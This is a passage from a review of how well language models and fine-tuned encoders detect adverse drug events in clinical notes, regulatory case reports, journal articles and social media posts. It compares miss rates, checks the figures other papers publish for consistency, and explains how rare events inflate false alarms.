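Human reviewers judged 94.3% of the extracted events valid. On 100 of the notes, an expert also listed the events, and the model found 84.2% of them. This is the highest share among the studies of general notes, though it rests on one expert's list. The sample also gives every kind of note equal weight, but UCSF has 8.6 million notes on inpatient care in internal medicine and fewer than 80,000 on outpatient procedures in children, so the share found across the whole hospital could be different.

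The team tried five other versions before this one. At first they sent GPT-4o about 80 notes at a time to save money. It returned 5 events from one block of 80 notes, but 224 when they sent 60 of the same notes one by one. In a later sample only about half of such events were valid, but even at that rate the model had missed more than nine in ten events when it received the notes together.

Giving the model one note at a time produced many more false events. In a sample of 62 notes, only 73 of 148 extracted events (49%) were valid. Thirty of the errors came from warnings to patients about what a drug might do. The prompt may have made this worse, because it still asked for "20 or more adverse events with each execution", an instruction left over from when each request held about 80 notes.

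They then gave the same 93 notes and the same prompt to GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o returned 159 events, of which 51 were valid. o1 returned 55, of which 54 were valid. The stronger model returned almost no false events, despite the instruction to find at least 20 events.

### Tying the event to the drug

Flagging a note is easier than naming the drug and the event in it. Katz and colleagues trained two encoder models for the harder task, one to mark drugs and symptoms and one to link them. On the 71 test notes that contained an ADE, F1 was 0.455 under relaxed matching. Sensitivity was 62% and precision was 37%.

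Across five training runs, the models missed 187 drug–event pairs. In 180 of these, they had marked both the drug and the symptom but failed to link them.

Those results hold only if someone has already removed every note without an ADE. When a model screened the notes first, F1 fell to 0.338. The program then missed 249 of 490 pairs (51%) over the five runs, because it lost every pair in a note that the screening model rejected.

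The May 2026 preprint *Relationship Extraction for Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Notes* tests generative models on the same task, using the 505 n2c2 discharge summaries and 2,555 outpatient notes from a hospital in New England. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and fine-tuned versions of them. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.524 against 0.381 for GPT-4o-mini. The miss rate can't be calculated from F1 alone. GPT-4o's sensitivity could be as low as 0.36 if every pair it reported were correct. If its sensitivity and precision were equal, it would have missed nearly half of the pairs.

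Fine-tuned encoder models have scored far higher than GPT-4o on n2c2, but on an easier task. *Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Dutch clinical free text documents* (Murphy, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 result in which three versions of BERT reached an F1 of 0.97 for links between drugs and ADEs. Those models started from drugs and events that people had already marked, and only had to decide which belonged together. GPT-4o also had to find the drugs and events, so the gap between 0.97 and 0.524 is weak evidence about which kind of model is better.

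Direct comparisons have given mixed results. Murphy and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which BERT models beat two GPT models at marking words related to ADEs in clinical notes. But Kim and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4, with a prompt designed to correct its errors, reached an F1 of 0.921 at marking adverse reactions and beat fine-tuned versions of Llama and DeepSeek. None of these comparisons includes a generative model from 2026.

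### Dutch notes and a misleading recall figure

Murphy and colleagues trained four Dutch-language encoder models and an older type of neural network on 102 intensive-care notes. Every note mentions at least one kidney injury that a doctor blamed on a drug. They counted each adverse drug event once, even if the note mentions it several times or links it to several drugs.

The best model, MedRoBERTa.nl, found at least one correct link for 37% of the ADEs. This rose to 60% when the cut-off was chosen with F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity. The model found every drug that the doctor blamed in 28% of the ADEs, or 50% with the F2 cut-off.

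The micro-averaged F1 for ADE links was at least 0.98 for every model. Only 0.64% of the drug–disorder pairs in the training data were ADEs, so a program that labeled every pair "not an ADE" would be right more than 99% of the time. The older neural network had the highest micro-averaged F1 when the models had to find the drugs and disorders themselves, but it found the fewest ADEs (22%).

The team also tested the models on 100 discharge letters from two other hospitals, 36 of which contained an ADE. They report a recall of 0.67 to 0.74 for MedRoBERTa.nl and conclude that it detected 67% to 74% of the letters with an ADE. This conclusion does not match their other figures. Specificity was 0.96 at the first cut-off, or about three false alarms among the 64 letters without an ADE. If the model had also detected 67% of the letters with an ADE, or 24 of 36, its precision would be about 0.90,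 but they report 0.79.

The figures do fit if "recall" is the average of two shares: the share of ADE letters that the model flagged and the share of other letters that it left alone. Solving for the first share gives:

2 × 0.674 − 0.959 = 0.39

At the cut-off that favours sensitivity, the same calculation gives 0.67, so the model seems to have missed 61% of the letters with an ADE at the first cut-off and 33% at the second.

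### Miss rates side by side

| Evaluation | Best model | What it had to find | Test material | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Six immune reactions | 263 older notes, 884 new ones | F1 only in the main tables |
| Bejan and colleagues, Vanderbilt | GPT models | Any immune reaction | 100 patients | 43% |
| Bejan and colleagues, other two sources | GPT models | Any immune reaction | 342 patients | 14% and 8% |
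| Katz and colleagues | BioBERT | Notes with an ADE | 217 notes | 24% |
| Katz and colleagues | BlueBERT and BioBERT, after screening | Drug–event pairs | 217 notes | 51% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | o1 | Drug–event pairs | 100 notes | 16% |
| *Relationship Extraction for Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Notes* | GPT-4o | Drug–event pairs | n2c2 and outpatient notes | F1 only |
| Murphy and colleagues | MedRoBERTa.nl | ADEs in intensive-care notes | 102 notes | 63%, or 40% with the lower cut-off |
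| Murphy and colleagues | MedRoBERTa.nl | Letters with an ADE | 100 letters | 61%, or 33% with the lower cut-off |

The lowest figures, 8% and 14%, come from texts in which someone had already described the reaction in detail. The 16% from Ludwig and colleagues is the most encouraging result on ordinary notes, and o1 is the only reasoning model in the table. The figures are only loosely comparable, because each team labelled different notes by different rules.

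### Why models miss events

Some harms are only implied, because the doctor recorded the drug and the symptom without connecting them. Katz and colleagues tried to imitate how a reader would connect them. Their program listed each symptom, had a language model rank the likely causes, and checked whether a drug was among the top two. It found only 58% of the notes with an adverse drug event. One recurring mistake involved amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that often makes the ankles swell. The model ranked heart failure and kidney trouble above the drug, so the drug was not in the top two. Giving the model reference material might help, and Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on Chinese notes in *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models*.

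The Dutch program also misses any link between a drug and a disorder more than four sentences apart, because it doesn't consider those pairs. BERT models cut off any text after the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Abbreviations are a particular problem in primary care, where the typical note in Manitoba was only 107 tokens long. Katz and colleagues had a language model rewrite each note in full words under standard headings. BioBERT's sensitivity rose from 63% to 76% and that of a similar model, BlueBERT, from 65% to 67%, though the confidence intervals overlap. Rewriting also made the notes longer, which put 26% of them over the 512-token limit. The headings put the doctor's plan at the end, so cutting a note to fit could remove the instruction to stop the drug. Rewriting might also add details the doctor never wrote, but the team found none in the 12 notes it checked.

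Confusing past and current events did little harm in the Boston system, changing F1 by less than 0.05 for each condition. In other studies, old reactions in the allergy list caused false alarms, but filtering them out can make a system miss real events. Ludwig and colleagues added a label for events in the history of the present illness so that users could ignore the allergy list. They had to redefine the label because it also excluded events that doctors had recorded in the physical examination, laboratory results and assessment. Models can also be asked for dates. In *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 date events in the 30 days after patients received engineered immune cells for blood cancers.

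Notes also change over time. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall in their 2025 scores to new note templates, different ways of describing symptoms and a wider mix of patients than in their development notes. Scores fell more for severity grading than for attribution or certainty. The team suggests that the phrases doctors use to blame a drug change less than the way they record symptoms. All of the notes came from one health system, so scores could fall further at a hospital with different templates.

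## Reading case reports sent to companies and regulators

Case reports are more uniform than hospital notes because companies send them to regulators in a shared electronic format called E2B, while each hospital chooses its own note template. A case report exists because somebody suspected harm, so a program reading one has to identify the events, the drugs and their order, but seldom has to determine whether the text describes an event at all. That question comes up earlier, when company staff search phone calls, emails and journal articles for cases they must report.

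### What makes a report valid

A case becomes reportable when it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), both of the FDA, explain in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* that a company with all four must prepare and submit a report, including any other relevant information it has. If a pharmacist phones a company about a 60-year-old woman who developed jaundice while taking its tablets, the case meets all four criteria. An anonymous comment that the tablets "wreck people's livers" mentions a drug and a harm but no identifiable patient, so it is not a valid case.

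Staff then decide whether the event is serious and whether it is expected. An event is legally serious if, roughly, it killed the patient, threatened their life, put or kept them in hospital, disabled them or caused a birth defect. A severe headache is usually not serious in this sense. An event is unexpected if the drug's prescribing information does not list it.

US regulations give companies 15 calendar days from first receiving the information to report an event that is serious and unexpected. European Union rules allow 15 days for serious suspected reactions and 90 days for non-serious ones. If a program overlooks a serious event in an email, the company misses the legal deadline without knowing it. An audit six months later may recover the case for the safety database, but the report will still be late. Ball and Dal Pan use F1 to compare systems in general, but they suggest that sensitivity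 may be the more important measure for this step.

### Coded fields as an answer key

A finished report has a narrative and coded fields for the patient's age and sex, the drugs with their doses and dates, the outcome, and the events as MedDRA terms. The narrative often contains valuable information that the fields lack. Niederlohmann (2026), in *Documenting symptom and context changes in individual case safety reports*, stresses the order of events and the circumstances around them. For example, the fields can record a rash and its date, but not that the patient ate shellfish that evening.

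VAERS received about 900,000 reports on COVID-19 vaccines by the end of 2022, all with MedDRA terms attached. A researcher could score a model against those terms without paying anyone to annotate the narratives.

The terms are only one reader's summary, though, and may leave out a symptom. MedDRA also has terms for normal test results, so a model that correctly reports no event for one of these is scored as having missed an event. The fields don't link each event to a drug. A FAERS report with three drugs and four events allows 12 drug-event pairs. The main guide to the right pairs is a code for each drug's role, which can mark only one drug as the primary suspect for the whole report.

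Experts often disagree with the primary suspect code. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three clinical pharmacy experts review 50 FAERS reports from 2024. The experts could assess 45 of them, and in 35 of those (78%) the code named a drug that they also held most responsible. The paper also describes reports outside its sample that named pegfilgrastim as the suspected cause of fever with a low white cell count in chemotherapy patients, although doctors give the drug to prevent that condition. These disagreements don't show that anyone misread a narrative, because the code records what the reporter or company suspected, whereas the experts judged the cause.

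Some fields are wrong, and others are empty. In the five reports that the experts could not assess, every drug had a start date later than the event. The day was always the first of the month, which suggests that someone entered the first when they did not know the day. Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, found a similar problem in VAERS, where the number of days to onset contradicted the description in at least four of 150 reports. Of the 5,346 reports complete enough for Jung and colleagues to use, 596 lacked the patient's age. The FDA already runs a program that extracts details such as age from the narratives.

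### How many events models find in narratives

Some parts of a case are much easier to extract than others. One system that Ball and Dal Pan reviewed scored an F1 of 0.91 for the reporter's occupation but 0.36 for the sentence that described the event. All the systems they reviewed predate the current generation of generative models.

AE-GPT, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 from 2024, extracted adverse events from VAERS reports about influenza vaccines. Some of the same researchers then studied COVID-19 vaccines. *Improving Entity Recognition Using Ensembles of Deep Learning* (Li, Viswaroopan and colleagues, 2024) combined a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with BioBERT and an older kind of neural network by having the three vote on each phrase. It used 621 VAERS reports, 9,133 tweets and 131 Reddit posts, although elsewhere the paper gives the number of VAERS reports as 230.

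The ensemble missed 74 of 811 events (9.1%), and 41 of the 792 events it reported were false (5.2%). Few results on clinical notes are nearly as good. But the miss rate is for all three sources combined, and VAERS reports were at most 6% of the texts, so the rate for case reports alone could be quite different.

The researchers also kept only texts that contained at least one word from a list of adverse events. This filter removes many texts in which people describe harm in their own words. The ensemble had trouble with such wording when it did occur, missing events such as "shaky", "achiness" and "a knot in my hairline". The event labels are also less reliable than those for vaccine names, with agreement between annotators of 0.73 against 0.94.

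Voting reportedly raised F1 for events from 0.786 for BioBERT alone to 0.925 under strict matching, and from 0.905 to 0.934 under relaxed matching. The relaxed gain is easier to believe, because the paper's error counts, which include 37 events with the wrong boundaries, give a relaxed F1 of 0.93, close to the published figure, but a strict F1 of only about 0.88.

GPT-4 without fine-tuning did far worse, with a relaxed F1 of 0.417 for events. That result is from 2024, but FDA staff found a similar gap with a newer model, Llama-4. In *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a pilot on about 800 annotated FAERS narratives. They trained BioBERT on 80% of the narratives, then compared it with Llama-4 on the remaining 160 or so. Llama-4 was given a prompt but no further training. They repeated the comparison on an existing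 set of VAERS reports.

| Narratives | BioBERT, fine-tuned | Llama-4, prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | F1 0.54 | F1 0.42 |
| VAERS | F1 0.53 | F1 0.31 |

Neither model did well. If BioBERT's sensitivity and precision on FAERS were equal, it missed 46% of what the annotators had marked.

The scoring penalized Llama-4 in particular because models had to mark the exact stretch of text, and one of Llama-4's typical errors was making up the start and end positions of phrases. A safety reviewer would not care about those positions if the event itself was right. Llama-4 also confused the labels, which the strict scoring of positions does not explain. Wu and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of what training can add, not as a verdict on large models.

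None of these studies reports a miss rate for FAERS narratives alone, and none tested a model that reasons before it answers. Ludwig and colleagues found 84% of the events in hospital notes with such a model, so a current reasoning model would probably do better than Llama-4 did here. Narratives in other languages also need to be translated, and a model can introduce errors at that step too.

### Reading a report and judging the cause

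Suppose a nurse reports that a patient got diarrhoea after starting an antidepressant, and the narrative mentions that a stool test found norovirus. A program that extracts "antidepressant, diarrhoea" is correct, because the nurse suspected that link. An assessor would probably conclude that the antidepressant did not cause the diarrhoea.

The deadlines for submitting reports depend mostly on what the reports say. Ball and Dal Pan include the likelihood of a causal link among the things a company must decide before submission, but only for reports from studies. When a nurse or patient volunteers a report, the company has to send it whether or not it thinks the drug caused the event. Assessors at the company and the regulator judge causation later, when they look at a series of cases.

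Three recent evaluations tested models on that judgement.

| Study | Reports | The model's task | Best agreement with experts | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 45 from FAERS | Pick one primary suspect drug | 92% of picks on the experts' list (ChatGPT 5.0) | Kappa 0.75 |
| Ha and colleagues | 55 from FAERS | Rate how likely each drug is to be the cause | Kappa 0.64 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Kappa 0.76 |
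| Abate and colleagues | 150 from VAERS | Work through a set of questions about a vaccine | 71% (GPT-3.5) | 94% |

### Picking the primary suspect

Jung and colleagues chose five reports for each number of drugs from two to 11 and hid the role codes. The experts rated every drug, and those with the highest rating in a report became its primary suspects. The model had to name one drug, and its answer counted as correct if that drug was among the primary suspects.

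ChatGPT 5.0 had hit rates of 87% to 92% with six prompts. The plainest prompt did best, though the differences could easily be due to chance. In early 2026 the team tried four newer models with one of the other prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 in instant mode and Gemini 3 Pro reached 91%, while ChatGPT 5.2 in thinking mode and Gemini 3 Flash reached 87%. Four pharmacy students also averaged 87%. A student typically took about ten minutes per report, while the models took less than a minute.

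The test is easier than it sounds, because 28 of the 45 reports had two or more right answers and six had at least four. Jung and colleagues also overstate their certainty that the models beat the FAERS code. They ran each model five times on the same 45 reports but calculated confidence intervals as if there were 225 separate reports. With 45 reports, a hit rate of 91% has an interval of roughly 79% to 96%, which overlaps the FAERS code's interval of 64% to 88%. The two hit rates differ by about six reports.

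The article does not break down the models' wrong picks by type. It tests only their judgement, because the researchers built each case from the coded fields and the models never saw a narrative. The researchers required exact dates for the drugs and the event, and only 5,346 of the roughly 1.5 million FAERS reports for that year met all their criteria. The sample is therefore about 0.4% of the reports, and its records are more complete than most.

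### Rating each drug

Ha and colleagues, from the same university, seem to have used the same 50 reports and added five more. Both samples come from 2024, include five reports for each number of drugs, and contain 325 drugs before the additions. The two studies are therefore closer to one body of evidence than two.

Here the models had to assign each drug to one of the six categories that the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre use, including "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". The team tried six prompts on each of four models: the Flash and Pro versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its full and "mini" sizes. The best of these 24 combinations had a kappa of 0.64, though choosing the best of 24 on the same cases tends to overstate how well it performs. The best result for GPT-5.4 was about 0.50.

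With a prompt that reached almost the same kappa, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same category as the experts for 80% of the drugs. Labeling every drug "unlikely" would have matched the experts for 61%, because most of the drugs in a long list did not cause the event.

The model's typical error was to misclassify drugs in the "possible" category. It labelled only 28% of them correctly, downgrading 41% to "unlikely" and upgrading 32% to "probable". Assessors also find this category hard because the evidence is incomplete or there is a competing explanation.

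Rating a drug "unlikely" when experts thought it at least possible is more worrying than the reverse, because it could rule out a drug that may have caused the event. Gemini 2.5 Flash made this mistake for about 17% of such drugs, based on summing the published counts, and it overrated about 10% of the drugs that experts thought unlikely. Ha and colleagues suggest using models to sort cases and sending every "possible" to an expert, but this would miss the drugs that the model had wrongly rated "unlikely".

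### Vaccine reports of myocarditis and pericarditis

Abate and colleagues also gave their models the narratives. They took 150 VAERS reports of inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it after COVID-19 vaccination, sent by July 2021, and applied a WHO procedure for judging whether a vaccine caused an event. Its questions are whether there is strong evidence for another cause, whether the vaccine is known to cause the event and the timing fits, whether there is strong evidence against a link, and whether other factors matter. Fixed rules turn the answers into a final category. A human expert classified 102 reports as "consistent" with a causal link and 38 as "inconsistent".

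Across the questions, GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert a median of 71% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 53%, while a second human expert agreed with the first 94% of the time. The researchers wrote only one prompt, so a better one might have helped, and both models are now old. Two of the paper's authors work for the vaccine maker GSK.

GPT-3.5 gave a final category that contradicted its own answers in 8% of the reports, and Gemini did so in 47%. Gemini typically answered that the event had happened within a plausible time after the vaccine, which is enough under the rules for a category of "consistent", but then chose another category. An ordinary program could eliminate these contradictions by applying the rules to the model's answers, but it could not correct wrong answers to the questions. GPT-3.5 missed a documented link between the vaccine and the event in 7% of the reports, and Gemini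 missed one in 13%.

GPT-3.5 also tended to do better on shorter reports. Descriptions had a median length of 225 characters in the reports on which it followed the procedure correctly and 361 in the others. Both are short compared with many real narratives, which run to several pages.

### Overconfidence, and the limit that experts set

In a pilot on a single series of cases, Wu and colleagues found that a language model treated ambiguous cases as good enough to decide on cause when human reviewers had concluded that they could not decide. The model and the reviewers agreed well on the clear cases. Kim and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude read adverse event reports and often named drug interactions that were not in the reference standard.

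Expert judgments of causality are not a firm standard for testing models. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human assessors fully agreed on a yes-or-no question about causality in only about 61% of cases. The Korean experts reached a kappa of 0.76, but they had practised together on other cases until they agreed well enough, and ordinary assessors would probably agree less. So a model can disagree with a panel and still be as good as another expert. This is much less of a problem when the model only has to extract which drug the reporter blamed, because a second reader can usually check the answer against the text.

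### Screening journal articles for reportable cases

Doctors publish reports of unusual drug reactions in journals, and drug companies have a duty to look for them. Staff run searches, read the abstracts and decide which ones contain a valid case. This is slow, and most abstracts are usually irrelevant, so a program that could safely discard those would save many hours.

There is little evidence on literature screening for drug safety. Only four of Kim and colleagues' 83 studies cover literature screening and retrieval. One of them, *Assessing the performance of large language models in literature screening for pharmacovigilance* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), compared several models. Kim and colleagues summarise the performance as good but heavily dependent on the model and the prompt. *Evaluating large language models for literature screening*, which covers screening for medical reviews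 and other purposes, reports that several methods exceed 95% sensitivity, but none consistently reaches 99%, the threshold it sets for replacing people. A method would miss 50 of 1,000 reportable cases at 95% sensitivity and 10 at 99%.

*Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification*, a conference abstract from November 2026, reports a sensitivity of 98.77% and a specificity of 98.22% for finding safety evidence in full articles. The system was compared with the final decisions of reviewers who had seen its recommendations and reasons, so a wrong recommendation counted as correct if the reviewer accepted it. The figures are also inconsistent, because the overall accuracy of 97.87% is lower than both the sensitivity and the specificity, and accuracy always lies between the two.

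*Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* (Glaser, Raghu and colleagues, August 2026) reports better results still. The researchers tested an unnamed commercial model on 89 articles that a specialist had already assessed, 25 of which had an adverse event in the abstract. The model was right about all 89, so its sensitivity was 100%. The researchers all work for GSK, which would benefit from doing less screening, and they do not say whether they wrote the prompts before or after seeing these articles.

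Finding all 25 events is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. More than a quarter of the abstracts contained an event, probably a higher share than an ordinary search would return. The model searched only the abstracts for events, so a case that appeared only in the full text could not count as a miss. It also summarised the full articles, and five of the 89 summaries had errors because the software could not extract complicated tables. Trial reports often list adverse events in such tables.

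Glaser and colleagues estimate a theoretical time saving of about 97%. They compare 30 minutes of computing with an estimated 890 minutes of human reading, at ten minutes an article, and leave out any time people spend checking the output. If staff read only the 25 flagged articles, they would need 250 minutes, a saving of about 70%, but they would not notice any case the model had missed. If they read every article, they would save almost nothing. *From Text to Signal*, by Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, proposes software that returns the patient, reporter, drug and event, each with a supporting quotation. This would shorten the check on flagged articles but would not help staff find cases missed in the others.

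## Finding events in social media posts

Most people who get a dry mouth from an antidepressant never report it, but some complain about it online. Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media*, reviewed 100 studies of programs that look for such posts. They write that these complaints seldom reach official databases because patients may not know the reporting system, may find its terms hard to understand or may not realise that a report matters, and because health professionals tend to report only serious events.

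### What posts add and what they lack

In one post in the review, a person taking quetiapine, an antipsychotic, describes slurring their words for a few hours after taking it and being mistaken for drunk. A clinician might record only that the patient stopped the drug, whereas the post shows why someone would want to. Posts also appear quickly, sometimes on the day of the first symptom, while a case report has to go through a reporter and often a company. Extraction scores can't show whether posts reveal a new harm sooner than reports do, because that also depends on what analysts do with the extracted events.

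Posts lack much of what a safety assessor needs. A username is seldom an identifiable patient, so many posts would not count as valid cases, and staff can rarely ask the writer a follow-up question. There is no examination or blood test to confirm what happened. Doses are often missing. *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,784 labelled mentions of drugs but only 733 of doses, in forums where people discuss doses a great deal.

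Nobody knows how many of a site's users take a given drug, so 500 posts about nausea can't be turned into a rate. Users also differ from patients in general. Nearly 60% of Twitter users are between 18 and 44, according to Guellil and colleagues, but older people take more medicines.

### Rare events and false flags

The table shows how the model from the 1,000-note example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, would perform on 100,000 posts. Its precision is 94% when half the posts describe an event and 14% when 1% do.

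| Share of posts with an event | Correct flags per 100,000 posts | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.86 |

A 2021 study reviewed by Guellil and colleagues put the share of tweets with an ADE at 5%. If the true share is 1%, specificity would have to be about 99.2% for half of the flagged tweets to contain one. Kim and colleagues list low specificity as a common weakness of large language models in drug safety work.

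Researchers often filter posts with a word list first, which raises the share of relevant ones. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) compared such lists with GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to decide whether a tweet was about opioids, not whether it described a side effect, but relevant posts are rare in both tasks. Among roughly 100 million tweets from September 2022, 492 contained "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, and 6.7% of those were about opioids. The best word list scored an F1 of 0.126, the same as flagging all 492 tweets.

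For "smack", which can mean heroin or a slap, the best list scored 0.009, which implies that only about 27 of the 5,895 tweets with that word were about opioids. The language models scored 0.82 to 0.97 on "fenty" and 0.54 to 0.86 on "smack". Some of that drop probably comes just from how rare relevant "smack" tweets are.

The team also tested the models on unfiltered tweets. F1 was 0.54 to 0.77 for the models and 0.08 to 0.54 for the word lists. The sensitivity used to calculate these scores is uncertain because one researcher read all 562 tweets that GPT-4 had marked as opioid-related or unsure, but only 1,500 of those it had marked as unrelated, leaving about 264,000 unread. If one in 1,000 of the unread tweets was about opioids, GPT-4 would have missed about 260, more than the 171 it flagged. At that rate, a random sample of 1,500 would be expected to contain only one or two opioid-related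 tweets.

### Competition results from 2025 and 2026

The SMM4H competitions have grown. *Overview of the 10th Social Media Mining for Health (# SMM4H)* (Klein, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) reports 57 registered teams and six tasks. *Overview of the 11th Social Media Mining for Health (#SMM4H)* (Lopez-Garcia, Acitores Cortina and colleagues, 2026) reports 110 teams and eight tasks. In both years, one task was to detect whether posts in several languages mention an ADE.

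In 2025 the task covered English, French, German and Russian. *Multilingual and Monolingual Adverse Event Classification using Transformers* (Caron, 2025) reports a macro-averaged F1 of 0.633 from fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa-Large, an encoder model trained on text in many languages. The 2026 task added Mandarin, Japanese and Farsi, with no training examples for Farsi. *Vinland_Vector at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2026* (Das, Aich and Chowdhury, 2026) reports 0.609 with the same encoder. Across all 2026 entries, the mean score was 0.547 and the median 0.580. The drop from 2025 is weak evidence about progress because the languages changed.

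Whether 0.609 is a good score depends on what the teams averaged. If they averaged the F1 scores for the two answers, "event" and "no event", a program that always answered "no event" would score about 0.49 on posts of which 5% contain an event, and the average entry would be only slightly better. If they averaged the F1 for "event" over the languages, the same program would score 0, and 0.609 would be a respectable result on rare events. Either way, a model could work in English and fail in Japanese without the average showing it.

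Caron did far better on another 2025 task, with an F1 of 0.951 for finding Reddit posts about reactions to the shingles vaccine or cases in which it failed. That system combined five copies of DeBERTa, another encoder. The task was easier because it covered one vaccine in one language, and the share of relevant posts was probably higher too.

### CADEC

Both of those competition entries used fine-tuned encoders. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning* (Baroian, 2025) compared encoders with a generative model, GPT-4o, on the posts in CADEC, where annotators had marked drugs, diseases, symptoms and other findings as well as ADEs.

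| Model | Labels to find | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | All five | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, long prompt with examples | All five | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt with examples | All five | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | All five | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt with examples | ADEs only | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

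When asked to extract only ADEs, GPT-4o missed about 11% of them. It seems to have easily beaten RoBERTa-large, the best of three encoders, but Baroian trained all three with one fixed setting and no tuning. Baroian also cites a 2022 system with an F1 of 0.867 for ADEs alone, about one point below GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o's clearer advantage is that it needed fewer labeled posts. Baroian fine-tuned it on 100, while the encoders were trained on about 800. GPT-4o may have seen the CADEC posts during its original training, which would inflate its scores.

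### Reddit posts about drug use

The ranking was reversed on REDOSE, Wang and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts. It contains 6,435 posts from seven forums, most of them about heroin, fentanyl and other opioids, so it mostly concerns illicit drugs rather than prescribed medicines. One forum is about Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction. A toxicologist labelled drugs, doses and effects. An effect is any change in body or mind that the writer attributes to the substance, so euphoria counts even though many of the writers wanted it.

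GPT-4 found 41% of the 128 labelled effects in the 367 test posts, but its precision was 0.07. It returned very roughly 50 correct answers and 700 wrong ones. BaseBERT, a fine-tuned encoder, found 23% of the effects with a precision of 0.42, or about 30 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. F1 was 0.12 for GPT-4 and 0.30 for BaseBERT. Both models did much better with drug names, where their F1 scores were 0.72 and 0.88.

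The scoring rules account for some of these errors. Matching was strict, so "depress respiration" did not count as a correct answer for "depress your respiration". Agreement between two annotators was only 75%. The researchers also scored the two kinds of model differently, counting a repeated phrase once per post for GPT-4 and every time for the encoders. GPT-4 received one example of each label. It read one sentence at a time, so it could not see a drug named in the previous sentence.

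Effects are also much more frequent in CADEC, which has about five ADEs per post, than in REDOSE, which has about one effect for every three test posts. A model that tends to find a side effect in whatever it reads will therefore have its score lowered only slightly on CADEC but a great deal on REDOSE. GPT-4 is also older than GPT-4o. The two studies don't establish which type of model is better for posts, but they do suggest that a CADEC score is a poor guide to how well a model will do on ordinary forums.

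### Counting side effects from flagged posts

Studies of large collections of posts usually count events rather than check each one, so the model's errors affect the counts. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for posts about two drugs, and nausea is described in 1% of posts about the first drug and 2% of posts about the second. The model flags 5.75% of the first group and 6.5% of the second. Nausea is twice as common in the second group but appears only 13% more common, because most of the flags in both groups are false.

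Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first drug this gives 0.0075 ÷ 0.75, or 1%. When events are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the researchers estimate the specificity at 0.96 when it is really 0.95, the formula gives 2.3%, more than twice the true rate. To measure a specificity of 0.95 to within half a percentage point, they would have to label about 7,300 event-free posts, far more than most test sets contain.

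An F1 score does not provide the numbers needed for this correction. Guellil and colleagues describe a 2022 study that collected about 811,000 tweets about vaccines. The best classifier in that study had an F1 of 0.919.

Error rates may also differ between the groups a study compares. In a forum for a new weight-loss injection, for example, many newcomers ask whether they will feel sick. A model that flags those questions as adverse events makes more false alarms there than in a forum of long-term users, so the new drug seems to cause more nausea. Researchers would need a labelled random sample from each forum to detect the difference in error rates. They would also need to decide whether to count posts or people, because one person may write ten posts about the same episode.

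### Typical errors

Slang changes faster than word lists do, and models recognise only some of the new terms. Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 others, and replaced the slang in them with the names of Pokémon characters to imitate slang that was new to the models. The four models had an average precision of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.59, so they identified most of the opioid tweets from context but missed 41%. Half of the tweets were about opioids. If only 1% had been, the same error rates would give a precision of about 34%, though this estimate is rough because it rests on about one false alarm per model.

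The words for the effects are as varied as those for the drugs. Posts in REDOSE include "WD" for withdrawal and "kill your hormones". Training on medical text may not help much, since BiomedBERT, trained on biomedical articles, found only 2.5% of the effects in those posts.

Irony and indirect wording can reverse the meaning of a phrase. In a post quoted in the review by Guellil and colleagues, the writer asks ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, how it expects them to sleep when their "stomach is a cement mixer". The annotators marked "sleep" as an ADE because the person could not sleep. In a post about quetiapine, they marked "sleeping" because the person slept too much. A program that extracts only the marked word gives the coder nearly the same text for opposite complaints.

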